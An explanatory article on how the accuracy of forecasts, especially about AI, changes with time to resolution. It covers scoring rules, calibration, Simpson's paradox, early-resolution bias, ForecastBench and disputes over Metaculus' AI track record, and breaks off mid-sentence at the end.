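# How forecast accuracy on AI questions changes with time to resolution

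## What a forecast horizon is and how accuracy is measured

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) give probabilities or dates for future events, such as a system passing a particular exam, a legislature adopting a law, or machines becoming able to do every job that people do. The forecasters include AI researchers, economists, hobbyists and a few people with a proven record of accuracy. Their forecasts look ahead anywhere from a few weeks to a century.

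The forecast horizons that carry the most weight in debates about the dangers of AI tend to be long. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 experts and practised forecasters how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that three years later, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes, and that the next batch is due to resolve in 2030. AI Impacts has asked AI researchers a similar question, in one version with a limit of a hundred years, according to the *FAQ* on its survey methods.

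Almost all scored forecasts resolved within a few years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. How far to trust an estimate for 2100 therefore has to be inferred from short-range forecasts, and the strength of that inference depends on how accuracy changes with time to resolution.

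### Forecast horizon

The horizon of a forecast, also called its lead time, is the time between when the forecast is made and when the outcome becomes known. Forecasts on the same question can have different horizons. If a question is open for five years, a forecast made at the start has a horizon of five years, and one made the day before the outcome is known has a horizon of a day.

For many questions, nobody knows the horizon in advance. For example, a January 2025 forecast of whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030 has a horizon of five years if there is no landing, but two years if astronauts land in January 2027. Sorting resolved forecasts by horizon can therefore partly sort them by outcome.

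Forecasts are commonly classed as short-term under one year, medium-term from one to ten years and long-term beyond ten. *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, by the pseudonymous analyst niplav, takes these boundaries from Muehlhauser's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), a study for a grantmaking foundation. The boundaries are only a convention. In the 2022 tournament, "short-run" questions ran to 2024, "medium-run" ones to 2030 and "longer-run" ones to 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Terms vary too, and niplav calls lead time "range" and keeps "horizon" for the lead time at which forecasts become no better than guesses.

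### Who makes the forecasts

Metaculus is a website where anyone can register and forecast. Unlike traders in a betting market, its users state probabilities directly, stake no money and build up a public record. The site combines their forecasts into a community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight.

Good Judgment grew out of a four-year forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, began in 2011. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers entered a team of online volunteers and won. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) recounts that they selected the most accurate 2% of the volunteers, whom they called superforecasters, and put them in teams. Muehlhauser reports that most of the project's forecasts had horizons of one to six months, so superforecasters earned the title almost entirely on short-horizon forecasts.

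The third source is surveys of AI researchers. Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led four rounds of one survey, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the first round drew 352 responses from people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The 2023 round drew 2,778 from six publication venues. Respondents are usually paid to take part, whether or not their forecasts prove right. Grace, writing for AI Impacts, advises readers to treat the answers as rough estimates.

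### Questions and how they resolve

A binary question has a yes or no answer, and the forecaster gives a probability for yes. One of Metaculus' examples is whether the US unemployment rate would stay above 5% through November 2021. The rate dropped below 5% before then, so the question resolved as no.

The answer to a numeric question is a quantity, and the forecaster gives a probability distribution over its possible values. On Metaculus, forecasters do this by dragging a slider to shape a bell curve, or several bell curves with different weights. A question about average weekly US jobless claims in July 2021 resolved as 395 thousand, the figure in the official source. Date questions work the same way, except that the answer is a date. A question about when the World Health Organization would next declare an international health emergency resolved as 23 July 2022. An answer can also fall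 outside the range of the scale. A question about the first flight of SpaceX's Super Heavy booster resolved as "later than 29 March 2022" because the scale ended on that date.

The surveys ask date questions in a simpler form. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) asked half of its respondents for the probability that AI would reach a milestone by each of three fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. It asked the other half for the years by which that probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The researchers then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves.

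Resolution is the decision on how a question turned out, under criteria written in advance. On Metaculus, only the site's administrators can resolve questions. They resolve a question as Ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, and annul it if the facts are clear but the wording does not fit them. Neither kind is scored. Metaculus warns that good questions are harder to write the further ahead they reach, because the author has to foresee more of the ways events might not fit the wording. Muehlhauser gives the example of a 1964 forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, which cannot be checked because it gives no figure for reliability.

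The researcher surveys have a milder form of this problem. Grace and colleagues defined a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in under a year, if it chose to. This is reasonable to ask experts about but hard to resolve, because a laboratory may be able to do something for years without anyone demonstrating it.

### The Brier score and the log score

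The commonest measure of accuracy for binary questions is the Brier score. Code the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, take the difference between the forecast and the outcome, square it, and average over all the questions. In the notation of the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*, with f for the forecast, o for the outcome and N for the number of questions:

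Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible score, and a person who always says 50% gets 0.25. (Some publications add up the squared errors for "yes" and for "no", which doubles every figure.)

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened:

Log score = ln(p)

Here higher is better. A forecaster who gave the outcome 100% gets 0, and everyone else gets a negative number.

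Suppose one forecaster gives an event 80% and another gives it 55%.

| Forecast | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it does not | Log score if it happens | Log score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.60 | −0.80 |

The bolder forecaster does much better if the event happens and much worse if it does not. It takes average scores over many questions to tell which of them had the better judgement. The averages work because both scores are "proper", meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating an honest belief. Some plausible rules reward exaggeration instead. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of the rule "your score is the probability you gave to the right answer", applied to rolling a six with a fair die. A forecaster who gives the true chance, about 17%, earns 0.72 on average, while one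 who says 5% earns 0.80.

For the Brier score the arithmetic is short. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecast is f, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (f − q)²

The first term comes from chance, which skill can't remove. The second is the forecaster's own error, which is zero when f equals q. If the true chance is 80%, a forecaster who says 80% has an expected score of 0.16, and one who says 55% has an expected score of 0.22. If the true chance is 55%, their expected scores are 0.31 and 0.25, respectively.

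Brier and log scores differ most for probabilities near 0% or 100%. If one person gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens, their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.98 and 0.998, but their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. If the event doesn't happen, their scores differ by less than 0.01 under either rule. So the choice of score matters a lot for rare events, and it takes many questions to tell whether a forecaster who says 0.1% is right or should have said 1%.

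For numeric and date questions, the log score is ln f(x), where f(x) is now the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the true value x. A narrow curve scores very well if the true value falls within it and very badly if it falls outside. A wide curve gets a middling score almost wherever the true value falls. Metaculus adds a small, uniform amount of probability to every curve so that no single miss can produce an unlimited penalty.

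Metaculus also averages each forecaster's score over the whole period for which a question was due to stay open. If the question resolves early, the score for the remaining time is zero. Otherwise, users could game the Moon question by forecasting nearly 100% at the start, when it can only resolve yes, and lowering their forecast towards the end. Because this average mixes forecasts from many horizons, an analyst studying the effect of horizon needs the individual dated forecasts.

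### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply, so about 20% of the events given a 20% chance should happen. Calibration is different from accuracy, though the two are easily confused. Muehlhauser points out that anyone can be well calibrated by repeatedly saying that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads.

Suppose thirty of a hundred questions turn out yes. A forecaster who gives every question a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help identify which thirty. A second forecaster gives 60% to forty of the questions, of which 24 turn out yes, and 10% to the other sixty, of which 6 do. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but partly separates the questions that turn out yes from those that turn out no. The first forecaster's Brier score is 0.21 and the second's is 0.15, where lower is better.

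In 1973 Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score along these lines. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* calls the three parts uncertainty, calibration and discrimination. Uncertainty is the score of a "base rate judge", who states the overall frequency on every question, as the first forecaster did. The Brier score is uncertainty plus a penalty for poor calibration, minus a credit for discrimination, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to the things that happen. For the second forecaster this is 0.21 + 0 − 0.06 = 0.15. With real data, an analyst usually has to round the forecasts into groups first, and the estimates of the parts have some bias.

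Calibration is also a property of a set of forecasts, so nobody can say whether a single estimate of 5% for some event in 2100 is well calibrated. The only test is whether about one in twenty of the events to which the same person gave a 5% chance happened, and no forecasts that far ahead have resolved yet.

### Baselines

A Brier score means little unless you know how hard the questions were. If half of the events in a set happened, a forecaster who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so a score of 0.20 shows some skill. If only one in twenty happened, a forecaster who said 5% every time would have scored just under 0.05, so 0.20 is very poor.

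Rescaling the Brier score does not correct for question difficulty. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, proposes a Brier Index, which is one minus the square root of the Brier score, expressed as a percentage. Perfect forecasts score 100%, and always answering 50% scores 50%. The index is easier to read, but a Brier score of 0.20 becomes 55% whether the questions are hard or easy. Epoch AI notes that the organisers of ForecastBench, an ongoing comparison of AI and human forecasters, therefore adjust the index for question difficulty.

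The more common remedy is to compare forecasts with a baseline, a simple rule that answers the same questions. The crudest baseline is chance. In his early studies, Tetlock gave every question a fixed list of possible answers so that he could compare experts with a "dart-throwing chimp" who picked among them at random. Metaculus' Baseline score also measures forecasts against chance, by rescaling the log score so that a 50% forecast on a binary question scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 100. An 80% forecast scores 68 if the event happens and −132 if it does not.

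Chance is easy to beat, though, because a forecaster only needs to know that most dramatic things do not happen in a given year. The base rate is harder to beat, but using it as Murphy's scheme does gives it an unfair advantage, since the overall frequency is known only after all the questions have resolved. Better baselines use only what was known on the day of the forecast. Two examples are "no change", which assumes a quantity will stay where it is, and "the trend continues", which extends its recent path. On a benchmark where AI systems have been improving every few months, the trend is much harder to beat than no change.

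A forecasting rule such as "predict no change" can also work well for most things over a month but poorly for many of them over ten years. People also choose different questions for the next month than for the next decade. So equal Brier scores on one-month and five-year questions are not evidence of equal skill, and in real data, forecasts on the longer questions sometimes score better.

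## Records on all subjects, and why longer questions can score better

Most online forecasts are about subjects other than AI. The larger records cover elections, epidemics, markets, sport and users' private lives, and they contain far more resolved questions than there are about AI alone. In some of these records, forecasts made years ahead scored better than forecasts made weeks ahead.

Two websites, Metaculus and PredictionBook, have public records long enough to include thousands of forecasts with horizons of more than a year. Metaculus opened in 2015. PredictionBook opened in 2008 and was much looser, letting anyone post a question or judge how it turned out. For *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, niplav scored about 44,000 forecasts on 13,356 PredictionBook questions and about 48,000 data points on 557 Metaculus questions.

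The Metaculus points are community predictions rather than individual forecasts, because the site released nothing else at the time. It gave them at up to 101 moments in the life of each question, and neighbouring points are often almost identical. On both sites the median horizon was about four months, and more than three-quarters of the forecasts had horizons of less than a year. The longest horizon was ten years on PredictionBook and just under four on Metaculus.

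### Three ways to compare forecasts

niplav explains the method with two forecasters, Bessie and Heloïse, and two questions about the weather. At midnight, Bessie forecasts whether it will rain the next day and whether the average temperature in a week's time will be above 20°C. Heloïse forecasts the same two things at ten in the morning. Both questions resolve as no.

| Question | Forecaster | Hours to resolution | Forecast | Brier score |
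|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Heloïse | 14 | 10% | 0.01 |
| Rain | Bessie | 24 | 30% | 0.09 |
| Temperature | Heloïse | 158 | 60% | 0.36 |
| Temperature | Bessie | 168 | 95% | 0.90 |

A comparison between forecasts pools all four rows, and the scores get steadily worse as the hours increase. A between-question comparison first averages the forecasts on each question, which gives 0.05 for the one-day question and 0.63 for the one-week question. A within-question comparison sets the earlier forecast against the later one on each question separately, and the later forecast was better on both.

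The three comparisons agree in this example, but they can easily come apart. Suppose the second question had been whether the average temperature would be above 50°C, and Bessie had said 2% and Heloïse 1%. Their scores would be 0.0004 and 0.0001. The one-week question would now have by far the better average, and the pooled forecasts would seem to improve with distance. Heloïse's later forecasts would still beat Bessie's on both questions. Only the within-question comparison holds difficulty fixed. (It does not hold the forecaster fixed, and Heloïse may just be better at this, so it takes many questions to separate the effect of time from the effect of who turns up late.)

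More than a year after the first analysis, niplav obtained the 228,872 individual Metaculus forecasts on 916 questions and repeated the whole analysis. The table shows all three sets of results. A positive correlation means that Brier scores rise, and accuracy falls, as the horizon lengthens.

| Comparison | PredictionBook | Metaculus, community prediction | Metaculus, individual forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
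| Between forecasts (correlation) | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Between questions (correlation) | −0.05 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Within questions (average rise in Brier score per extra day) | 0.0025 | 0.0030 | 0.0027 |

In the first analysis, horizon explained less than a thousandth of the variation in scores between forecasts. Both correlations were statistically significant, but almost any correlation would be with more than 40,000 points. The tests also assume that the points are independent, and 101 readings of the same community prediction are not. The individual Metaculus forecasts show a clearer loss of accuracy. Their fitted Brier score rises from 0.157 just before resolution to about 0.18 a year out, though horizon still explains less than 1% of the variation.

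Across different questions, the Metaculus correlations between how long a question ran and its score are indistinguishable from zero. The PredictionBook correlation is small but probably real, and it is in the opposite direction from what one would expect. A question's average score was better by about 0.008 for each extra year it ran.

The within-question results are the ones that match common sense, since forecasts of the same question became more accurate on both sites as resolution approached. The size of the effect is harder to interpret than its direction. For PredictionBook, niplav had to drop every question with fewer than ten forecasts, leaving 849, because pairs of forecasts made almost simultaneously produced nonsensical slopes. The daily figures also cannot be extended to long horizons, because at 0.003 a day the Metaculus line passes 1, the worst possible Brier score, within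 a year.

Short questions probably dominate that average. If forecasts on a one-week question improve from 0.25 to zero, the slope is 0.036 a day. The same improvement over two years has a slope of 0.0003. An average of such slopes confirms that people learn as the date approaches, but it doesn't measure how much worse a five-year forecast is than a one-year forecast.

Before running the second analysis, niplav wrote down forty forecasts about what it would show. They scored slightly worse than answering 50% every time.

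### Estimates of when forecasts become guesses

If accuracy falls as the horizon grows, there should be some horizon at which forecasts are no better than guesses. niplav tried to find it by fitting two types of curve to the Brier scores: an exponential curve that starts at zero, and an S-shaped logistic curve that starts at 0.125 or below. Both rise with horizon and level off at 0.25, the score for always saying 50%. The estimate is the horizon at which the curve reaches 0.24.

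| Data | Logistic curve | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| Between forecasts, PredictionBook | 18 years | 1.5 hours |
| Between forecasts, Metaculus | 3.7 years | 75 days |
| Between questions, PredictionBook | 1.2 days | 1.7 hours |
| Between questions, Metaculus | 4.6 days | 9.3 days |
| Within questions (mean), PredictionBook | 10²¹ years | 123 years |
| Within questions (mean), Metaculus | 5 × 10²⁰ years | 4.4 years |

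(The post's own summary table swaps the two websites in several cells. These figures follow the output of its code.)

In the first row, the same PredictionBook forecasts yield an estimate of 18 years with the logistic curve and an hour and a half with the exponential curve. Average scores on the site were around 0.16 at both short and long horizons, but both curves have to rise to 0.25. The logistic curve can rise so slowly that it stays close to the data for years. The exponential curve has to start at zero, and it fits best by jumping to 0.25 almost at once. Each estimate therefore reflects the shape of the curve far more than the forecasters' behaviour. The 18-year figure is also well beyond the longest forecast in the data.

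The within-question figures have a different fault. Their means are billions of times the age of the universe because a few questions produced almost flat curves. Their medians, 4.18 days for the logistic curve and 4.64 days for the exponential, are exactly the same on both websites. The formulas return those values if the fitting program never moves from its starting guess, so the program seems to have done no fitting on a large share of the questions.

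A better fit would not fix the method, because 0.25 is the wrong threshold. Unless half of the questions resolve yes, someone who knows only the base rate scores better than 0.25, so forecasts that add nothing to the base rate could still never reach 0.24. niplav warns readers not to put much faith in the numbers, and none of them can support a claim about how far ahead people can forecast.

### Better scores beyond five years

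In 2021 Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, built on niplav's code and grouped the forecasts by horizon. The PredictionBook data had grown to 47,548 forecasts by 1,846 users on 14,033 questions.

| Time to resolution | Forecasts | Brier score | Expected Brier score if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 |
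| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 |

The forecasts with the longest horizons had the best scores. The last column helps explain why. It shows the score the same forecasts would have earned on average if events had happened exactly as often as the users said. This score falls as the forecasts get closer to 0% or 100%.

From the top row to the bottom, the actual score improves by 0.022 and the expected score by 0.020, so the gap between them, the penalty for poor calibration, hardly changes. Longer questions scored better because users felt able to give more extreme probabilities on them, mostly low ones, and not because users were better at judging the distant future. In the samples behind Dillon's calibration charts, forecasts below 10% make up about 27% of those under a year and 44% of those over five years.

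Dillon checked whether the best forecasters had made most of the long forecasts, which could have explained the better scores, and found no difference in the mix of users across horizons large enough to matter. Skill on the site varied a lot. Users who made a single forecast averaged 0.245, barely better than always saying 50%, while the 76 users with more than a hundred forecasts averaged 0.153.

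The bottom row is also weaker evidence than its 1,369 forecasts would suggest, because one event can affect many long forecasts at once. For example, Dillon expects that the pandemic affected a wide range of forecasts made in 2015. A few heavy users also made many of the forecasts in the full dataset, including one person who made 4,301.

For Metaculus, Dillon used 798 resolved yes-or-no questions and averaged the community prediction on each one over the time it spent in each group. Here the results went the other way, with the Brier score worsening from 0.151 with less than a year to go to 0.167 in the next group and 0.169 in the last. The published table labels the last two groups "2–4" and "5–10", without a unit. Those labels cannot be years, because they repeat two rows of an earlier table that sorts users by how many forecasts they had made, and the text and charts refer to one to two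 years and more than two years. The Metaculus figures therefore almost certainly don't include a separate score for horizons of five to ten years.

Some of the contrast between the sites may come from how the groups were built. Many Metaculus questions appear in more than one group, first as distant questions and later as near ones, so the comparison is partly between the same questions at different times. PredictionBook had only about three forecasts per question, so its comparison is mostly between different questions.

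Later Metaculus data showed no stronger pattern between questions. In March 2023, the correlation between how long a question ran and its Brier score was 0.01 across 1,374 questions. The site still had only eight questions with a scorable forecast at five years before resolution.

### Easier questions and Simpson's paradox

Even if accuracy falls with time to resolution on every question, it can rise with time to resolution in the pooled data. This reversal, called Simpson's paradox, can occur when the short-range and long-range forecasts cover different mixes of questions. An invented example with 2,000 forecasts shows how.

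| | One month ahead | One year ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Hard questions | 0.15 (900 forecasts) | 0.22 (100 forecasts) |
| Easy questions | 0.04 (100 forecasts) | 0.06 (900 forecasts) |
| All questions | 0.139 | 0.076 |

Forecasts made a year ahead are worse on both hard and easy questions, but their overall average is much better because nine in ten of them are on easy questions.

The PredictionBook results fit this pattern. Longer questions scored better than shorter ones, but earlier forecasts scored worse than later ones on the same question. A simple way to remove differences in difficulty is to subtract each question's average score from the score of each forecast on it. After that adjustment, forecasts made longer before resolution score slightly worse on both websites.

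One reason longer questions can be easier is the subjects people choose. niplav suggests that long questions are more often about population, climate or the motion of bodies in space, which scientists can model well, while short ones are more often about markets and elections. Some systems also become easier to predict as they settle down. The position of a swinging double pendulum is hard to predict a second ahead, but in an hour it will be hanging straight down.

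A low base rate has the same effect on scores. People tend to ask about next month's election because the result is in doubt. When they ask about the next ten years, they often pick something dramatic and unlikely. Forecasters can score well on such questions without knowing anything about the particular event.

Neither reason necessarily holds over longer periods. niplav points out that slow-moving systems that are predictable over a few years may be close to random over decades or centuries. Good scores on five- to ten-year questions are therefore no reason to expect good scores on fifty-year questions.

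### Fewer events than forecast

Dillon also found that events happened less often than forecast on both websites, and that the gap was larger at longer horizons. On Metaculus, the community prediction was very well calibrated with less than a year to go but too high at longer horizons.

To measure the effect on PredictionBook, Dillon took half of the data from users with at least 25 forecasts and fitted a straight-line correction for each horizon. With p for the stated probability, the corrected probabilities were:

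- under 1 year: 0.940p − 0.015
- 1–3 years: 0.912p − 0.107
- 3–5 years: 0.893p − 0.084
- over 5 years: 0.859p − 0.109

The formulas adjust a 50% forecast to 45% for horizons under a year and to 32% for horizons over five years. They are rough, and Dillon advises treating them with some scepticism. The last formula gives a negative probability for a ten-year forecast of 10%.

The tables leave out the base rate at each horizon, but it can be estimated. In the samples behind the charts, the average forecast was about 41% for horizons under a year and 30% for those over five. With the corrections applied, that implies that about 37% of the short-range forecasts and between 15% and 20% of the long-range ones were about things that happened. Anyone who had given those percentages every time would have had a Brier score of 0.23 on the first group and between 0.13 and 0.16 on the second. The users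 scored 0.162 and 0.140, so they beat the base rate comfortably within a year but may not have beaten it at all beyond five years, where their scores were best. The estimate is crude, and the test is demanding because nobody knew the base rates in advance. Still, it suggests that the users did better at short range once the base rate is taken into account, whereas the Brier scores alone give the opposite impression.

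Dillon suggests that users neglected base rates. Most PredictionBook questions asked whether some particular thing would happen, and people may hesitate to give a very low probability to something that sounds plausible and has years to happen. Dillon admits to the same reluctance. Forecasts near 50% were, if anything, rarer at long horizons, which is evidence against another explanation, that users defaulted to 50% when they had no information and did so more often for distant events.

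Another explanation involves no mistake by the forecasters. Dillon sorted forecasts by the time until the question actually resolved, not by the time until its deadline. Suppose that in 2010 people gave each of 100 events a 50% chance of happening by 2020. They are perfectly calibrated, so 50 of the events happen, at a rate of five a year. The 25 that happen by 2015 go into the group for horizons under five years, where every answer is yes. The group for longer horizons gets the remaining 75 questions, of which 25 resolve yes and 50 resolve no. In that group, events given a 50% chance happen a third of the time.

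Some of the shortfall that Dillon found must come from this sorting, because both sites have many questions that ask whether something will happen by a certain date. How much comes from sorting is unclear, but someone could find out by repeating the analysis with the planned dates, which every PredictionBook question has in addition to its date of judgement.

### Early-resolution bias

This kind of question also creates a problem for anyone who scores forecasts before all the deadlines have passed. A question about whether something will happen by 2040 can resolve as yes at any time before then, but it can't resolve as no until 2040. If an analyst in 2030 scores only the questions with known answers, all of those answers will be yes.

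Suppose that in 2020 a group of forecasters give 100 events a 50% chance each of happening by 2040. They are perfectly calibrated, and the 50 events that happen are spread evenly over the twenty years. By 2030, 25 have happened and 75 questions are still open. An analyst who scores only the 25 resolved questions will find that every event given a 50% chance happened, and will conclude that the forecasters were far too cautious. Once all the questions have resolved in 2040, 50 of the 100 events will have happened, which matches the forecasts.

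The effect on the Brier score depends on the probabilities the forecasters gave. The next table shows the same exercise for perfectly calibrated forecasts of 20% and 80%, again with 100 events each.

| Forecast | Events that happen by 2030 | Brier score in 2030, resolved questions only | Brier score in 2040, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 40 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

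In 2030, people who correctly thought an event unlikely appear much less accurate than people who thought it likely. Somebody who had said 99% for everything would have an almost perfect score. Many milestone questions about AI can resolve early only as yes, so a tally of the milestones AI has reached will favour whoever expected them soonest. The bias runs the other way for questions about whether something will last. For example, a question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100 could resolve early only as no.

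Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, tested the effect by simulating 100,000 random events, each with its own deadline, and a forecaster who knew the true probability of every one. Lehmann checked the forecaster's calibration at ten points in time. At the first nine, events seemed to happen more often than the forecaster had predicted. The forecasts matched the observed frequencies only at the tenth, when every deadline had passed.

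Lehmann then looked for the bias in real data, using 435,259 forecasts on the 2,018 yes-or-no questions that had resolved on Metaculus by August 2024. Only 35 of the questions had deadlines after that date. One asked whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, and they did so in 2021. Including those 35 questions, under 2% of the total, raised the observed frequency of events by 1.47 percentage points for any given forecast. The shift is modest because most questions in the data had short deadlines. It would be much larger in a set of questions mostly about the 2030s and 2040s.

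The remedy is to score only questions whose deadlines have passed, including those that resolved early. Metaculus does this in its public track record, according to Lehmann. This method excludes some answers that are already known, and for some forecasts it requires a long wait. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published the chances of large earthquakes in parts of California over the following thirty years. In 2019 an earthquake of magnitude 7.1 struck near Ridgecrest, in an area where the survey had put the chance of one above 6.7 at less than 10%. Nobody can judge the whole set of forecasts fairly until 2038, even though this one looks like a miss.

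To solve this, Lehmann prefers to ask for probabilities spread over time. If the forecasters in the example had also given each event a 25% chance of happening by 2030, an analyst could score all 100 of those forecasts in 2030, when 25 would resolve yes and 75 no. The researcher surveys that ask for probabilities at 10, 20 and 50 years come close to this, if someone can establish whether each milestone has been reached.

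niplav and Dillon both scored every question that had resolved, so their data contain some early-resolution bias. It cannot explain why events happened less often than forecast, because it adds answers of yes. If anything it hid part of the shortfall.

Early resolution also affects tests of AI systems. Researchers often test a system on past questions whose answers it should not know. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, compare this to a visitor from 2035 who asks whether anyone will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because a no could not be confirmed until 2040. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one widely used dataset, and at least 10% in another, had resolved early. The first dataset included a question on whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. A system that works out it is being tested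 on the past can get such questions right without any forecasting. Their remedy, much like Lehmann's, is to use only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the date of the test.

### ForecastBench and fixed lead times

A cleaner way to study the effect of time to resolution is to ask the same question for several dates, all fixed in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does this for some of its questions. Every two weeks, it draws 1,000 questions from a bank that it updates each night. AI systems answer all of them, and the organisers periodically put a subset of 200 to superforecasters and members of the public.

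A program writes some of the questions from templates, using public datasets on subjects such as conflict, the economy and share prices. One example asks whether, on a given date, the number of protests in Niger will be at least 10% higher than this month's figure. For each of these questions, forecasters give eight probabilities, for dates 7, 30, 90, 180, 365, 1,095, 1,825 and 3,650 days (ten years) ahead.

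This design removes two of the problems above. The subject is the same at every horizon, so nobody can choose easy subjects for distant dates. The answer depends on the figure on the resolution date, so a question cannot resolve early in one direction only.

Some horizons are still easier to forecast than others. Whether a share price will be higher in a week is close to a coin toss, but most broad share indices have risen over ten years, so a forecaster who knows this can do well on the longer question without knowing anything about the company. The Brier scores at 7 days and 3,650 days will therefore need to be compared with a baseline for each horizon, such as how often similar figures rose over past periods of that length.

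ForecastBench takes the rest of its questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, including Metaculus. Forecasters give one probability per question for these, so there are no fixed lead times. Until a question resolves, the organisers score each forecast by how close it is to the latest crowd forecast on the original site. This is a reasonable stopgap for ranking forecasters, but a forecast can agree with the crowd and still be wrong.

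The benchmark's published comparisons of people and AI are averages over many questions. In the first round, in 2024, Karger and colleagues found that superforecasters were clearly more accurate than the best AI system. The gap had narrowed by the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, which gives Brier scores of 0.101 for the best model at that point, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and the institute projected that they would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028.

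The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system comes from Cassi AI, followed by systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. These entries could use extra tools, additional training and combinations of several models.

Good Judgment, which has a stake in the answer because it sells superforecasters' forecasts, disputes the emphasis. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the company points out that superforecasters still lead the overall table, and by a wide margin on questions from markets and forecasting sites. Both accounts can be right, because superforecasters can lead the overall table by a margin too small to distinguish from luck.

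Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* says that only a fraction of the questions have resolved, and that most of those are dataset questions at the shortest horizons. A program can do well on these by looking up how much a figure usually moves in a week or a month. So the parity reached in 2026 applies mainly to forecasts over weeks and months.

ForecastBench began in 2024, so none of its forecasts with a fixed horizon of more than a year can have resolved yet. The first three-year forecasts fall due in 2027, the first five-year ones in 2029 and the first ten-year ones in 2034.

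## AI questions on Metaculus and in benchmark contests

By 2023, enough of Metaculus' AI questions had resolved for several people to score the forecasts. Their results are now dated, since they stop around the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Most of the forecasts were for two years ahead or less.

### The dispute over "near chance"

*Exploring Metaculus’ community predictions* (Grilo, 2023) found that the community prediction was much less accurate on AI than on other subjects. Its average Brier score was 0.126 across the whole site but 0.237 in the "artificial intelligence" category. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so Grilo described the AI forecasts as close to random.

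Metaculus (2023) disputed this two months later in *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*. Grilo's figure covered only one of the site's AI categories. Metaculus staff combined four of them and found 152 resolved questions, of which 64 were binary and 88 had a number or date as the answer.

| | Binary questions (Brier score) | Number and date questions (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
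| Weighted prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| No information | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The weighted prediction, which the site calls the Metaculus Prediction, gives more weight to users with better records and then makes the result more extreme. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to questions with numeric answers. It treats every possible value x as a yes-or-no question, "will the answer be x or less?", and averages the Brier scores for those questions. Lower scores are better in both columns.

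A score of 0.207 is harder to get than its closeness to 0.25 suggests. Metaculus notes that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores worse than 0.207 on events with a true chance of between about 30% and 70%. To average 0.207, the community must have given probabilities far from 50% on a fair number of questions, usually in the right direction. Metaculus staff also simulated the 64 questions assuming the community's probabilities were exactly right, and nearly a quarter of the simulated scores were worse than 0.207. The score is therefore not evidence of bad calibration, although 64 questions are too few to detect anything but large errors.

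The base rate is a tougher baseline than a coin flip. In Grilo's AI category, 36.5% of the questions resolved yes, and forecasting that probability every time would have scored 0.232. The community prediction did slightly worse, at 0.237, while the weighted prediction did much better, at 0.168. Nobody knew the base rate in advance, so *Metaculus’ predictions are much better than low-information priors* (Grilo, 2023) also tested a simple rule that estimates it from past questions in the same category. On AI questions, that rule did worse than the community, at 0.248. The community's advantage over simple rules was therefore modest on the larger set of 64 questions, though "near chance" is too harsh a description.

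The forecasts of numbers and dates beat their baseline by a larger margin. But that baseline spreads probability evenly over the range chosen by the question's author, and anyone who looks up the current value can usually improve on it. The analysis doesn't compare the forecasts with simple predictions of no change or a continuation of the recent trend. On these questions, the weighted prediction was slightly worse than the plain median. Peter Mühlbacher, one of the three Metaculus staff who wrote the analysis, explained in a comment that the community had been overconfident on the questions it got most wrong, and that making its forecasts more extreme made those errors worse.

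Neither side sorted the AI forecasts by horizon at first. When a reader asked how accurate they were further ahead, Grilo replied with figures from the site's own track record:

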